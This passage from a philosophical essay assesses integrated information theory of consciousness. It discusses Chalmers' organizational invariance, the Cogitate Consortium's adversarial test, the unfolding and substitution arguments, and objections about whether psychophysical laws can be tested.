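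It is less clear that the theory is complete. Albantakis and colleagues hold that the structure accounts for every property of an experience "with no further or 'ad hoc' ingredients". Proponents have used it to explain why space feels extended, and are working on the flow of time and the experience of objects. These are all structural features, so the redness of red is a harder test. Someone who thinks that a circle of hues and a circle of notes could share a structure will ask what makes one of them coloured. The theory rules out this case, because it implies that identical structures would be identical experiences, but this doesn't explain the colour.

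The argument from the essential features of experience to the physical conditions is also weaker than it looks. Albantakis and colleagues argue that their conditions are sufficient for consciousness because no other feature is essential to every experience. But the features that all members of a kind must have may also belong to things outside that kind. Every melody takes time, has parts and forms a whole, and so does every football match. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from experience to physics as an inference to a good explanation, and it needs to be supported as one.

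Chalmers expected the fundamental laws to entail his higher-level laws, but integrated information theory conflicts with one of these, organizational invariance. Suppose surgeons replaced Anna's brain with an ordinary computer that simulated each neuron and its effects on the others. Chalmers would conclude that her experience was unchanged. Albantakis and colleagues, however, consider only the size of unit at which integrated information is greatest. In a computer, that unit might be a small group of transistors, wired nothing like Anna's brain. Her experience might then vanish or break up into many tiny ones, even though she went on describing the tomato.

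*Integrated information theory* (2026), an assessment of the theory, stresses that the theory is non-computational. Its proponents use an algorithm to calculate quantities related to experience, but they do not think that running an algorithm makes anything conscious. They might accept that a silicon brain was conscious if its chips were physically connected the way neurons are. Anyone persuaded by Chalmers's thought experiments about fading and dancing qualia will count the case of the simulated brain against the theory, but its proponents think the case shows that those thought experiments rely too much on what people would say.

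Albantakis and colleagues also deny that they are proposing a psychophysical law. They write that the identity they propose is not a correspondence "between the properties of two separate things", and they hope to account for everything physical through causes and effects, without assuming laws. But nobody can derive from physics that a structure of causes and effects is an experience, so this identity functions as a fundamental law by the standard Chalmers and Jackson applied to other identities. A dualist could adopt the whole calculation and say that the experience accompanies the structure. Every prediction would be the same, which is why Chalmers thinks that scientists can leave the choice between laws and identities to philosophers.

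### A test agreed in advance

In April 2025, *Nature* published the largest direct test of integrated information theory so far, by a group known as the Cogitate Consortium. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared the theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a network involving the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Leading proponents of both theories took part, and Chalmers was a co-author. The two sides agreed on the predictions, and on what would count as failure, before researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

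The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for a few particular targets and did not have to respond to the other pictures. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 102. The remaining 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

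| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex must carry it too |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears |
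| Which areas act together? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly |

On the first question, a computer trained on the electrode recordings could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent using activity in the prefrontal cortex. It could also tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal activity. This was a problem for the workspace theory, because participants presumably experienced the direction of the face too.

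On the second question, 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicted. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pair of responses. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive equipment cannot explain this failure, because the same analysis detected responses elsewhere in the brain when pictures disappeared.

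On the third question, neither theory's prediction succeeded on the measure chosen in advance. A second measure found brief connections between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas, which fitted the workspace theory, but not the lasting connections at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory predicted. Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenged central claims of both theories and did not declare a winner. Proponents of the workspace theory later published their own interpretation.

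This was a good test of where to look in the brain but only a very indirect test of a fundamental law. Nobody measured Φ, and proponents had to add assumptions about how the brain is wired to derive a prediction about the back of the cortex from the mathematics. They could give up those assumptions and keep the mathematics. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this and say the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. Even the first prediction was not critical for integrated information theory, because the theory concerns what a system does to itself, not what an outside observer can decode from it.

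The experiment also needed a bridging principle. The researchers assumed that participants experienced each picture for as long as it was on the screen. This is very plausible, but the recordings would have been the same if the participants had experienced nothing. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in mice and non-human primates. The researchers will be able to study single neurons in more detail, but must rely on less secure assumptions about what the animals experience.

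### The same answers from different wiring

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support integrated information theory. Their "unfolding argument" relies on the fact that two networks can produce the same outputs even if only one of them contains feedback.

Suppose a light either flashes or stays off each second, and a device has to indicate whether the number of flashes so far is odd or even. One device has a single unit that feeds its state back into itself and changes state at every flash. Another has no feedback and passes a record of each second down a chain of units, and a final layer counts the flashes. If the light flashes twice, stays off for a second and flashes again, both devices indicate odd, even, even, odd. The second device needs more units the longer it has to run, but one can build it for any limited period. The first device has some integrated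 information because its state affects its own next state, whereas the second has none because no part of it affects its own later state.

The same is true of much larger networks, so the argument continues as follows.

1. Researchers find out what a system experiences from its reports and other behaviour.
2. For any network with feedback, there could be one without feedback that behaves in exactly the same way for a given period.
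3. So no such evidence could show that one is conscious and the other is not.
4. If integrated information theory is true, the network with feedback may be conscious, but the other cannot be.
5. So the theory is either false or untestable.

The theory is false if the second network's reports are good evidence of experience, and untestable if they are not. Measuring the two networks' internal processes would not help, because the question is which of those processes go with experience.

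Kleiner and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel generalized this in 2021 in what is often called the substitution argument. To test a theory of consciousness, a researcher uses it to predict an experience from what is happening inside a system, then compares the prediction with the experience inferred from what the system says or does. If the insides and the behaviour can vary independently, one could substitute a system that behaves the same but has different insides. The prediction would change but the inference would not, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. If the insides and the behaviour cannot vary independently, because the theory defines experience by what the system reports, the prediction and the inference will always match and the theory is unfalsifiable. The first problem affects most brain-based theories, including the workspace theory. Chalmers's law connecting experience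 with awareness is closer to the second, since he already accepts that clinical cases cannot refute it.

One reply is that nobody has such a substitute for a human brain, and that one without feedback would have to be unimaginably large. This is true but weak, because Chalmers's own arguments also rely on operations that no surgeon could perform. A better reply, from Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues in 2020, is that the argument relies too heavily on behaviour. Proponents of integrated information theory start from their own experience, look for the best explanation of it, and only then extend the theory to other systems, so they are not committed to trusting every system that produces the right answers.

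Chalmers should not agree to that either, since his own arguments exclude systems that merely imitate people, such as the giant table of responses. A researcher can trust human reports because they come from creatures similar to herself, and give less weight to the reports of a vast network built to imitate them. She can then test the theory on people. If they still described vivid experiences while a drug blocked the feedback in their cortex, that would be strong evidence against integrated information theory. Some evidence already comes from the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. People can lose much of it and still report rich experiences. Proponents attribute this to its parts working largely independently of one another.

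These replies show that the theory can be tested, but much of the original problem remains. A law based on integrated information and a law based on behaviour could make the same predictions about every human being but different predictions about the network without feedback. Physicists similarly use general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole, from which no signal can reach them. They trust the theory there because it has outperformed its rivals everywhere else. No psychophysical law has yet outperformed its rivals in the human case.

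### Whose observations count?

The cognitive scientist Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, thinks no such law will ever be found or tested. On his view, scientific findings are those that any observer could in principle reproduce, whatever their point of view. Since experience exists only from its subject's point of view, he considers looking for a science of it a category error, like looking for a science of the meaning of life. He asks how psychophysical laws could be "stated, tested, or confirmed", and from whose perspective. He is criticizing the version of the idea that leads to panpsychism, but his question applies equally to the dualist's laws.

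Love's best example is a power grid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that some very simple but highly connected systems would have enormous values of Φ, and Love mentions that a suitably connected grid might therefore have a higher Φ than a human brain. The grid cannot tell anyone whether it feels anything, so nobody would ever know if the theory were wrong about it. Love adds that even pain researchers, whose subjects can speak, treat what people say as the best evidence and have no biological test that could overrule a person who says she is in pain.

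For a system as alien as a power grid, the only answer to his argument seems to be to extend a law that has succeeded elsewhere. The argument is less convincing about people. Kleiner's formalism is one way to state a psychophysical law, and Crusoe could refute a law by experiencing something it excluded. His observation would be private, but anyone else with a similar brain and the same equipment could repeat the experiment on themselves. This is a weaker test than physics allows, since two people can observe the same physical event, but it is much more than is possible for the meaning of life, about which nobody can make a prediction that an experience would refute.

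Love accepts that correlations between brain activity and reports are a proper subject for science. Kleiner raises a problem with such reports. If physics is causally closed, everything that carries information between scientists, such as sound waves and printed words, depends only on other physical things. He argues that what a person says would then not depend on their experience, so they could not communicate anything about it. If scientists cannot communicate about experience, they cannot study it together, and Chalmers's assumption of causal closure undermines the science he hopes for.

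This argument assumes that a message about something must depend on it directly. But low pressure causes both storms and falling barometers, and a sailor who knows this can learn about a storm from a barometer even though neither causes the other. Similarly, if a brain state causes Anna's report and also, by a psychophysical law, comes with her pain, Ben can learn about her pain from the report. The sailor, however, has seen many barometers and storms, while Ben has observed both the report and the pain only in his own case and has to assume that the same law holds for Anna.

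Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, base their framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious on the same single assumption, that people can discover a lawful connection between a system's observable properties and its experience. They allow for dualism with such laws but set epiphenomenalism aside, because they think experiences without effects would leave no evidence. If the barometer is a good comparison, excluding epiphenomenalism is too strict, because an experience with no effects could still share a cause with the report that reveals it.
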